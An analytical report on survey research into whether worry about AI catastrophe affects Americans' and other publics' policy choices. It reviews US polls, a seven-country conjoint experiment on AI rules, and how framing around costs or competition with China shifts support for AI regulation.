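# Does worry about AI catastrophe change how people vote and what costs they accept?

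## How to tell whether a stated worry affects choices

Since 2023, US pollsters have repeatedly asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity. In Ipsos's surveys for Reuters, roughly six in ten have said yes each time. Campaigners for stricter AI laws cite such figures as evidence of what voters want. A sceptic might reply that people can agree with a frightening statement without acting on it, and may still vote on the price of petrol. Survey researchers have ways to test whether a worry affects decisions, though each has known faults.

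### Catastrophe worry and general unease

Catastrophe worry is a stated concern that AI could cause mass harm, escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. In the latest poll, a six-day online survey that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of the 3,526 registered voters polled said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The margin of error was 2 percentage points.

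The share was already about this high in May 2023, when Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* put it at 61% of all adults. In August 2025, 58% of adults feared that AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity*. Among voters alone, the share was about the same in August 2025 as this October, although in the intervening year AI agents hacked into corporate computer networks and prominent researchers publicly warned about extinction.

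The make-up of the group worried about AI may have changed more than its size. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a threat to humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which uses a different question, found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and 44%. The more closely worry follows ideology, the harder it is to tell a vote cast out of worry from a vote the person would have cast anyway.

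The share of people who say they are worried also depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 38% were "very" concerned, though, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. When asked which troubled them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, so worry about AI catastrophe includes more than one fear.

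General unease about AI is more common than worry about catastrophe. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Since 62% worry about catastrophe, at least 46% of voters must hold both views, which is at least about three-quarters of those who worry about catastrophe. When one of these voters backs a candidate who promises to rein in AI, researchers cannot tell from the vote alone which fear motivated it.

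Opposition to data centres can also rise without a matching rise in worry about AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports on surveys of Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country did not change by more than sampling error.

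### Opinion and salience

A person can firmly believe that AI might end in disaster without that belief affecting their vote. Such a belief lacks salience, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take. In the May 2023 poll, 61% saw AI as a threat to humanity and 82% were worried about a recession. Respondents could say yes to both, so these figures don't show which worry matters more to them. That would take a question that makes them choose between issues or rank them.

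Climate change is the obvious precedent. Polls in the 2010s showed wide agreement that it needed action and wide support for measures such as a carbon tax, yet in the 2016 exit polls neither party's voters ranked it among the issues that had most influenced them. (Exit polls usually offer a short list of issues to pick from, so a low showing partly reflects the list.)

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people in the spring and again four months later, in the summer. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.64 between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the spring answers didn't help predict the summer ones. Some of the change is ordinary noise in survey answers. Still, people hold these views only moderately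 firmly, and a campaign could plausibly shift them in either direction.

### Four tests

A worry can show itself in choices at four levels of difficulty.

1. Support at no cost: the person backs a policy, such as stricter AI regulation, in answer to a question that mentions nothing they would lose.
2. Support at a named cost: the person still backs it in answer to a cost-framed question, meaning one that names what people would give up if the policy went ahead (faster progress, say, or a lead over China).
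3. A declared vote: the person says that a candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.
4. A cast vote: the person votes differently because of AI.

The tests are ordered by how much a person must give up, though a badly designed question can change that order. People give up almost nothing by saying how they would vote if the question mentions no opponent or other issue. Actual votes also differ in how much people must give up. Choosing the candidate who is more cautious about AI in a party primary means giving up little, whereas in a general election it may mean voting against one's own party.

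To choose a candidate based on AI policy, a voter must also see a difference between the candidates on it. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24%. Even so, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better on AI. This gap seems to reflect party loyalty more than knowledge of either politician's AI policy.

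Support at no cost is the easiest to show, and Annenberg's spring survey of 1,330 adult citizens shows it clearly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents said government had done too little to regulate AI. The share rises with pessimism:

| Expected impact of AI on the US over ten years | Say government has done too little |
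|---|---|
| Very positive | 43% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very negative | 83% |
| All respondents | 65% |

The "very positive" group is small, 7% of the sample or about 90 people, so its 43% figure could be off by more than ten points. An error of that size would not explain a 40-point gap. The overall figure rose to 68% in the summer survey, but that rise is within sampling error.

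People who expect worse from AI want more regulation of it, but the question doesn't measure whether they would accept the costs. Respondents could choose only "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount", with no cost mentioned, so someone who would accept slower economic growth to get AI rules gives the same answer as someone who would drop the idea if their bills went up.

Annenberg's figures don't show how support would change if a follow-up question named a cost. Support is 83% among the most pessimistic people and 43% among the most optimistic. If 40 in every 100 people in each group withdrew their support, it would fall to 43% and 3%. The gap between the groups would be the same, but even the most pessimistic would no longer have a majority in favor. If only the pessimists withdrew support at that rate, both groups would stand at 43%, and pessimism would no longer predict support.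 Support could also stay at 83% among the pessimists and fall among everyone else.

None of the centre's AI questions in either survey was about extinction or loss of control, so "very negative" answers may reflect concern about lost jobs or children's safety. And 43% of the most optimistic respondents also wanted more regulation, which suggests that much of the demand for it has little to do with worry of any kind.

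### Questions that make people choose

A poll question that names a cost tests a worry only if respondents see that cost as a loss. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows AI development, and 86% were in favour and 9% against. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. For the majority, then, the slowdown in Quinnipiac's question was closer to a benefit than a cost. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, gave its 1,202 respondents the opposing arguments before they decided. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for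 regulating AI that were before Congress. That is a harder test than Annenberg's, though a general argument about innovation is much less concrete than a sum of money.

A forced choice makes respondents pick one of two options, so they can't say they want both. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The question doesn't measure how much of a lead the 73% would give up. Some may not have thought they were giving up any, since they may believe that careful development is how a country stays ahead. The result also depends heavily on how attractive each option sounds, and few people like to oppose developing AI "responsibly".

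A conjoint experiment comes closer to measuring how much something matters to people's choices. Respondents see two profiles side by side, which may be candidates, products or packages of AI rules, and choose one. The researchers vary every feature of the profiles at random, so over thousands of choices the profiles with a given feature are on average the same in all other respects as those without it. Any difference in how often people choose them must come from that feature. Researchers usually report the marginal mean, which is the average rate at which people choose profiles with the feature, across all combinations of the others. If 1,000 people each make five choices between two packages, they see 10,000 packages in total, of which about 5,000 include mandatory safety tests. If they choose 2,900 of those, the marginal mean is 0.58. It would be 0.50 if people were indifferent to the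 tests. (In half of the pairs, both packages have the tests or neither does, which moves the figure towards 0.50. Where only one has them, 0.58 means that people choose it 66% of the time.) If the packages also differ in cost, the researchers can compare how much safety tests attract people with how much, say, higher prices deter them. The seven-country experiment on AI rules uses this design.

A marginal mean above one half does not prove that most people want the feature. If 30 people in 100 always choose the package with safety tests, and the other 70 lean slightly against the tests and choose it 45% of the time, the package wins about 62% of contests even though 70% of people would rather not have the tests. The marginal mean may be more useful for elections, where a committed minority can matter more than a lukewarm majority, but a referendum counts how many people are on each side.

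Vote-intention items, which ask whether a candidate's position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate, are the cheapest of these measures and probably the worst. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, ran a series of experiments on this "change format" and found that it measures change badly, largely because people report the level of their attitude instead of the change in it. A loyal supporter of an indicted politician may say that the indictment makes them more supportive when they mean that they support the politician in spite of it. The paper's main result, that the change format gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the alternative Graham and Coppock propose, still stands after the published *Errata*, which corrects some numbers and a table.

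Graham and Coppock's alternative, the counterfactual format, asks for a person's present attitude and then for what it would have been had they not known the information. The difference between the two answers is the change. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a trial the company ran during the pandemic, in which 39% of people who got the change format said they had become more concerned about COVID, against 17% of those who got the counterfactual format. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, and SurveyMonkey sells surveys, but the direction fits Graham and Coppock's result. Similarly, if 60% of voters say that a candidate's support for AI safety rules makes them more likely to vote for her, some of them were already voting for her and others like the rules but will never cross party lines, so she gains no votes from either group.

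### What bends the answers

Hypothetical bias is the tendency to accept costs in a survey that one would not accept in practice. Poll respondents don't have to pay what they agree to, and they haven't just been through a month of opposing advertisements. Washington State's carbon-tax votes give an idea of how large the bias might be. Surveys showed majority support for a carbon tax in the US, but the state's voters rejected one in 2016 and again in 2018. In a 2019 working paper, *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor estimated that the campaigns had cut support by 20 points. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in support where a campaign took place with the change where none did. They traced opposition in the average precinct to resistance to higher energy prices. In a 2022 version of the paper, they forecast that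 no other state is liberal enough to pass Washington's policies.

The 20-point drop reflects whatever voters learned from the campaigns and whatever opponents' advertising persuaded them of, as well as their reaction to a real price. Energy bills are also more familiar than the costs of AI regulation would be. But a drop of that size would turn 65% support into 45%, even if voters were as worried as before.

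An opt-in panel is made up of people who volunteer to answer online surveys. Pew Research Center (2025) instead recruits its panel by randomly sampling residential addresses, which gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection. Pollsters who use volunteers weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else that those traits don't capture, and AI use is likely to be one. In Annenberg's summer survey, which used a randomly recruited panel, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap held after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. If online volunteers use AI more than other people do, an opt-in poll will understate pessimism about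 AI even after weighting. The effect on measured opposition to local data centres would be small, because 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users were opposed.

The long Reuters/Ipsos series probably combines random and non-random samples. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes a randomly recruited panel for the August 2025 poll. For the May 2023 poll, Reuters gave a "credibility interval", which pollsters generally use when the sample is not random. A three-point difference between the two polls should therefore not count as a trend.

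A sponsor's interest affects a poll mostly through the choice of questions, their wording, and which answers are published. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covers battleground races for Congress and draws on 2,830 likely voters from web panels for its House districts. It reports that in the Senate battlegrounds 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. In the same release, an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that the results are why the country needs AI legislation now. This does not make the numbers false, and Annenberg, a university source with no bill to promote, found a majority in the same direction. A sponsor can influence the size of a majority more easily than its direction, and a full list of questions and answers is the best protection. Annenberg publishes one, including the 8% who think that government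 has already regulated AI too much.

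## An experiment on AI rules in seven countries

In December 2025, two political scientists at Swedish universities had 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States choose repeatedly between competing proposals for AI rules. Respondents had already said how risky they thought AI was. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a preprint released in July, reports that respondents preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, and that those who saw AI as a risk had a stronger preference for safety.

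### The proposals

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A proposal had only three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms.
- It applied either at the national or at the international level.

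Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The experiment produced 128,151 choices.

Each of the three blocks opened with a short text giving a hope and a fear about AI in that area, which respondents read just before choosing. The workplace text set productivity and economic growth against the loss of many jobs. The policing text set efficiency and security against bias, over-policing and lost privacy. The warfare text mentioned missile systems that can operate with little or no human oversight, and set battlefield advantage against arms races and doubts about human responsibility. Lundgren and Tallberg included these texts partly so that "innovation" would not sound vaguer than "safety".

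The polling firm Dynata recruited respondents from its opt-in online panels and weighted the answers by age, gender and education. The panels had few people with little schooling. In India they made up 5% of the sample, and some respondents there have 17 times the average weight. This makes the estimates for India, South Africa and the UK noisier than those for the other four countries.

About 61% of respondents passed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The preferences of these 8,631 people were much the same as those of the full sample and, if anything, slightly stronger. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses in advance, including those about perceived risk, which makes it less likely that they got their results by trying many comparisons and reporting only those that supported their hypotheses.

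### Safety against innovation, country by country

Across the seven countries, respondents chose 56.3% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 43.7% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap in marginal means of 12.5 points. They favored rules written by governments over rules written by firms by only 2.9 points, and international rules over national ones by the same margin. The purpose of the rules therefore mattered about four times as much as who wrote them or whether they were international.

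| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) | Safety's share of direct contests with innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
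| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 61% |

The label "n.s." means a difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column is converted from the first, as explained below.

In China the gap in favour of safety is not statistically significant. Its p-value is 0.072, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about seven times in 100 if Chinese respondents had no preference. The sample was large enough to show that any gap is small. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the true gap is probably between zero and three points, a small fraction of the American one. India's gap also falls short of significance, with a margin of error more than twice as wide. Both gaps become significant when Lundgren and Tallberg drop the weights, but the sample then represents each population less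 well.

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.30 in Germany. But the gap between safety and innovation was about 16 times as large in Germany as in China. Chinese respondents wanted regulation written by the government but hardly minded whether it served safety or innovation. Agreement that AI needs rules can therefore be a poor guide to how people will choose between rules with different purposes.

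American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that Americans favour multinational and public-private oversight of AI, so answers may depend on whether people are asked who should oversee AI or where the rules should apply. Americans did have a clear preference about the purpose of the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which leans towards innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility, is the approach furthest from what respondents want, including Americans.

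This looks less like a conflict in the ratings. Safety added only about a fifth of a point to a proposal's average rating on the seven-point scale. Adding up the estimates for the three features gives 4.8 for the most popular combination (safety, government, international) and about 4.5 for the least popular (innovation, firms, national). Both lie between "neither support nor oppose" and "somewhat support", so respondents who chose safety were mostly choosing between two proposals they found acceptable.

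### What the gap means in a two-way contest

Safety proposals won about 56% of their contests and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12.5 points, but these figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. When a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, it won about 61% of the time. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The survey software never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each had seven possible opponents, three with the same purpose and four with the other. Out of every 100 appearances of a safety proposal, about 43 were therefore against another safety proposal, and it won half of those, about 21. It won 56 in total, so the other 35 wins came from the 57 contests against an innovation proposal, which gives the 61%.

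So when two proposals differed in purpose, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. If the software had drawn each feature independently, the purposes would have matched half the time, and the same gap would imply about 62%. These figures are averages that include pairs in which the other two features also differed, sometimes in favour of the safety proposal and sometimes against it.

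Single-question polls produce much larger majorities, such as 86% for safety standards in a Quinnipiac poll and 73% for safe development in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether effective regulation or free development of new technology mattered more, and between 55% and 73% chose regulation. According to Euronews (2025), 11% to 20% chose free development.

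Much of the difference between 61% and these figures comes from the choice of countries. In Germany, the only country in both the experiment and the YouGov poll, respondents to the experiment chose safety in 68% of direct contests. YouGov's ranges imply that at least 73% of Germans who took a side chose regulation. In the US, the figure is 65% in the experiment and 76% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, excluding people who chose neither option. The remaining gap of about ten points is not surprising, because respondents in the experiment had two other features to weigh, and anyone who clicked at random pulled the result towards 50%.

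Respondents picked the first of the two proposals on the screen 55.8% of the time. The advantage of coming first was about half as large as safety's advantage over innovation. This doesn't bias the estimates, because safety and innovation proposals appeared first equally often, but it does suggest that many respondents would have been content with either option.

The 61% is also a share of choices, not of people, so it could come from a committed minority or from a mild preference that is widely shared.

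### Whether worried people choose differently

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents, "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?" Answers ran from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). They compared people who answered 5 to 7 with people who answered 1 to 3, leaving out those who answered 4. The gap between safety and innovation was "substantially larger" among those who saw a risk. Lundgren and Tallberg plot the gap for each group without giving numbers, so the size of the difference is known only roughly. Perceived risk had much less effect on whether people preferred governments to firms or international to national rules. This supports the finding, since worry about AI should affect what people want rules to do more than who they want to write them.

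Two other measures gave a similar result. People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than those who thought them predictable. In all three areas, people who expected AI to harm them also preferred safety more strongly than those who expected it to benefit them. The abstract describes this last group as seeing AI as "personally consequential", but the test in the supplement is about expecting personal harm, which in the workplace most likely means losing a job.

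Lundgren and Tallberg give a figure for one group difference, between elite and non-elite respondents. They counted as elite the 1,632 people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, and compared them with the 6,446 who had none of the three. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If the non-elite gap was near the overall 12.5 points, the elite gap was about 4, and safety would win only 53 or 54 of every 100 direct contests. Elite respondents also favoured government over firms by 8.6 points more than the others did. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned to compare these groups in advance.

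Some of the apparent difference between social classes, including the result on perceived risk, may also be a difference between countries. By the study's definition, 48% of respondents in India and 35% in China had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the UK and the US. A pooled elite group will therefore contain many Indian and Chinese respondents, whose preference for safety was the weakest in the study. The elite's preference for government rules is consistent with this, since that preference was by far the strongest in China. Lundgren and Tallberg report no adjustment for country here.

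The same could be true of perceived risk, because Chinese respondents were also the most optimistic about AI. Suppose that in country A everyone favours safety by 20 points, however worried they are, and in country B everyone favours it by 1 point. If 70% of the worried people live in A and 70% of the optimists live in B, pooling the countries will give a gap of 14.3 points among the worried and 6.7 among the optimists. Worry would seem to double the preference for safety even though it had no effect in either country. The real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but Lundgren and Tallberg report the comparison only for all seven countries combined.

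Other evidence suggests that some of the link is real. In a separate analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people within the same country on whether AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw it as an opportunity, after adjustment for age, education, income and other traits. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, found that perceived risk plays a significant role in support for regulating AI, including slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. Their data come from a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the US, so differences between countries can't explain the result. The analysis also accounted for political orientation, education, income and other factors. But respondents only said whether they supported these measures, so this is evidence about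 opinions, not about choices between options.

Even on opinions, the link is modest. The 0.63-point difference is about the same as the difference between people with high and low education (0.66) or high and low incomes (0.62). People who saw AI as neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation 0.21 points less than the optimists did. Before any adjustment, the correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, so knowing how risky a person thinks AI is would hardly help predict whether they want it regulated.

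Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, so they can conclude that a safety purpose caused people to choose a proposal more often, but they couldn't randomise who was worried. People who saw AI as a risk also had less confidence in technology companies (a correlation of −0.37) and in their government (−0.26), and a general distrust of powerful institutions could produce both the worry and the choice of safety. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the link between the two, because people who had just said that AI is usually a risk may have felt some pressure to choose the safety option.

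Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences, so worry about AI was probably not just a proxy for being on the left. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about incomes, ownership and the role of government, and pooled respondents from seven countries with very different party systems. Their finding may not hold for the US alone, and it doesn't contradict the widening gap between American liberals and conservatives in YouGov's surveys.

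### Risk to society and catastrophe

No question mentioned extinction, loss of control or mass harm. A person who thinks AI will destroy jobs and fill the internet with fake videos could reasonably answer "always a risk" without thinking about human survival. The texts before each block mentioned jobs, privacy and bias, which would have reinforced such everyday readings.

The scale can also miss people who worry about catastrophe, because it measures how often they think AI is a risk, not how bad they think the risk is. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make most people richer, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone, might well answer "usually an opportunity", and the study would count them as unworried. Quite a few people who worry about catastrophe hold some version of this view, and putting them in the wrong group would make the effect of their worry look smaller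 than it is.

Warfare, which involved missiles under little or no human control, was the closest of the three areas to catastrophe. If fear of catastrophe were driving the choices, the preference for safety should have been clearly stronger there. It was 13.7 points in warfare, 12.1 in the workplace and 11.8 in policing, differences close to what sampling error could produce. Respondents preferred international rules more strongly in warfare (5.0 points, against 2.2 and 1.6), so they were paying attention to the area.

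This weakens the case that the experiment detects worry about AI catastrophe, but it doesn't settle the matter. Missile systems with little human oversight differ greatly from an AI system that escapes everyone's control, and a respondent could fear losing control of AI without thinking much about missiles.

### A choice without a price

None of the proposals in the experiment came with a stated cost, such as higher bills, slower growth or a foreign rival catching up. Choosing safety did mean passing up a rule to promote innovation, which is a loss of some kind, so among the four tests this one falls between support at no cost and support at a named cost.

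In principle, researchers could easily add a price by giving each proposal a fourth feature, such as an extra cost per household of $0, $100, $500 or $1,000 a year, drawn at random like the others. If each extra $100 cut a proposal's chance of winning by 5 points, a safety purpose that raised the chance by 12.5 points would offset $250 a year. Researchers could calculate that amount separately for people who fear catastrophe and people who don't. Worry would clearly affect what people accept if the worried group would give up $600 and the other group $150, but not if both groups stopped at $200, even if they answered other questions differently.

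No conjoint experiment on AI rules from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put a price on them in this way. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* (Gallego, Kuo and Raviv) used a similar design in a mid-2024 survey of 45,135 people in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China. Respondents chose between international agreements that varied in how many countries joined, who wrote the text, how strict enforcement would be and which problem they covered, but not in cost. They preferred agreements with many members, UN leadership and some means of enforcement.

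Gallego and colleagues also had respondents rate and rank seven risks of AI, including existential risk, which the study described as "catastrophic outcomes". Autonomous weapons and job displacement came up most often as concerns, but in the experiment, agreements on privacy won more support than agreements on weapons or jobs. Gallego and colleagues say the reason is unclear and suggest that people may think governments are better able to do something about privacy. If so, people can fear one risk most and still support action on another, so a ranking of fears may not show which policies they want most. This may apply especially to extinction, because many people doubt that any rule would help.

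*Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026), a conjoint experiment registered in March, comes closer to testing what people will give up for safety. Respondents see AI traffic-management policies that differ in safety outcomes and in how much data the system collects, so greater safety can mean less privacy. Before and after, they say how important each of three policy goals is to them, which will show whether facing the trade-off changes their priorities. The registration contains no results. The study also concerns road safety, which is much more familiar than AI escaping control.

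*Preferences over AI Regulation*, by Gallego and Kuo, comes closest to a test with real costs. They surveyed people in the same six countries between April and August 2024, giving them arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and alternatives to government rules, on subjects including privacy, misinformation, security and lost jobs. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most countries. On most subjects, the arguments about cost reduced support the most.

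Gallego and Kuo conclude that drawing attention to the costs of regulation can reduce citizens' concern about AI. They measured support for regulation, however, and that can fall when people are just as worried as before but decide that the proposed remedy is too expensive. Washington State's carbon-tax votes would fit that explanation. Even a substantial drop in support can leave a majority in favor of a policy, particularly if support starts at 70% or 80%.

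Economists have calculated, without surveying the public, how much reducing the risk of AI catastrophe is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that would be $5,000 a year each, and the paper suggests that spending about 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified. Because these figures are based on how officials value lives, they don't show that voters would agree to pay. A conjoint experiment could offer respondents prices from zero to $5,000 a year and find the price at which most stop choosing the safer option.

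## Safety rules or staying ahead of China

American politicians who oppose strict AI rules warn that the rules would let China win, and rarely talk about household costs. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, have argued that regulation could make the US lose its technological lead. Pollsters have therefore asked Americans about this loss more often than any other. The question may also be a better test than one about an invented sum of money, because many respondents have already heard the argument from a politician they trust.

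In almost every poll on this question since 2024, more people have chosen caution than speed. But the cautious share ranges from 43% to 80%, and much of that spread comes from wording. Some questions include a warning that stricter rules could make the US lose its position. Others offer a choice between a "careful" approach and a "fast" one without mentioning any loss.

### Questions that name the loss

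In March 2025 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters which of two views was closer to their own. One favored strict rules on AI "even if it slows innovation and makes American companies less competitive globally", and the other favored fewer rules "even if it increases AI risks". In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% wanted strict rules and 20% wanted fewer, which leaves about 18% unsure. Few polls on AI present the two sides this evenly.

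The question didn't name China, but Change Research had just asked about US policies to slow China's AI development, so most respondents probably had China in mind. Becoming "less competitive" is also a milder loss than coming second in a race. The stated aim of the strict option was to make AI "safe and fair", which covers biased hiring software as well as an AI that escapes human control. Democrats were the most likely to choose strict rules, but majorities of independents and Republicans chose them too.

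A year later, Change Research mentioned China explicitly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Swartz, the firm's head of product, gives no percentages, which Change Research keeps in a data portal for account holders. In 2025, stricter rules had majority support in every party. For 2026, Swartz writes that "more Republicans want regulation of AI than oppose it", which could describe a 45–40 split or a 60–30 one. If Republican support did fall from a majority to a plurality, two likely reasons are the mention of China and Republican leaders' arguments against regulation during the year.

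POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, gives the clearest figures for Trump voters, separating those who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement from those who don't. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China develops faster as a result. MAGA voters split 42% to 42% between that option and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

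In the same poll, about three in four Trump voters wanted the government either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for companies, and only 13% wanted it to stay out. That question didn't mention any downside to regulation. When POLITICO mentioned China, the share of Trump voters who favored caution was between 42% and 54%. Part of the drop comes from the wording, since "broad principles" is a weaker demand than "well-regulated". Even so, the China argument seems to reduce support for AI rules a good deal among the voters who are most used to hearing it.

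Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in an online survey in March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Of those surveyed, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% weren't sure. Republicans (48%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (42%) to choose limited regulation, but with a few hundred people in each party, that gap is within sampling error. The question measures which outcome people fear more, and a person could fear Chinese leadership more but still want strict rules if they doubted that the rules would lead to it.

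### "Careful" against "fast"

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations. The pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file and interviewed about three-quarters of the respondents by phone, which is a stronger method than most polls on this subject use. The wording is weaker, because people could choose "careful development" without accepting that the US would lose anything or opposing the development of AI.

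In May 2026, Fox News pollsters asked whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public interest or to promoting innovation. Unlike the December question, this one did not mention China. According to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% chose the public interest and 19% chose innovation, the same split as in December. If voters cared strongly about leading China, more of them should have chosen the faster option in December. Perhaps China matters little to voters. More probably, phrases such as "careful development" and "protecting the public" are so appealing that people barely consider the alternative, since answers do change in polls that state plainly what would be lost.

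The age gap reversed between the two polls. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour the careful approach, Fox News reported. In May, when the question did not mention China, the older group was far more likely to favour protecting the public, by 88% to 66%. Older Americans seem to be both the most eager to protect the public and the most swayed by mention of China. The two questions differed in other ways, and a sample of 1,000 includes few under-30s, but other surveys also find that older people care much more than younger ones about leading the world in AI.

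The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, asked similar questions in 2024. TIME reported that in the institute's June poll of 1,040 people, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In this question, the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it because they were worried about China.

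A second question in the June poll came closer to a real choice. Half the voters wanted the US to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% preferred an all-out race for powerful AI that would leave China decisively behind. But the first option assumes that the US is ahead and can impose its restrictions on everyone, including China, so it doesn't involve falling behind either.

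The institute polled again in July 2024, this time asking what Trump should do if he won a second term. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that respondents favored, by 15 points, keeping Americans safe from AI over keeping the US ahead of China. Safety got 48% among both Trump's and Biden's voters. Respondents also preferred, by 43 points, more secure AI models that would protect against Chinese competition to less secure ones that might protect free speech. So fear of China can add to support for caution when a question presents caution as protection against Chinese competition.

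| Survey | Stated cost of the cautious option | Cautious side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation, less competitive US companies | 62% | 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become the world leader | 43% | 33% |
| POLITICO, May 2026, non-MAGA Trump voters | China develops faster | 54% | not given |
| POLITICO, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | China develops faster | 42% | 42% |
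| Fox News, December 2025 | None | 80% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | None | 50% | 23% |
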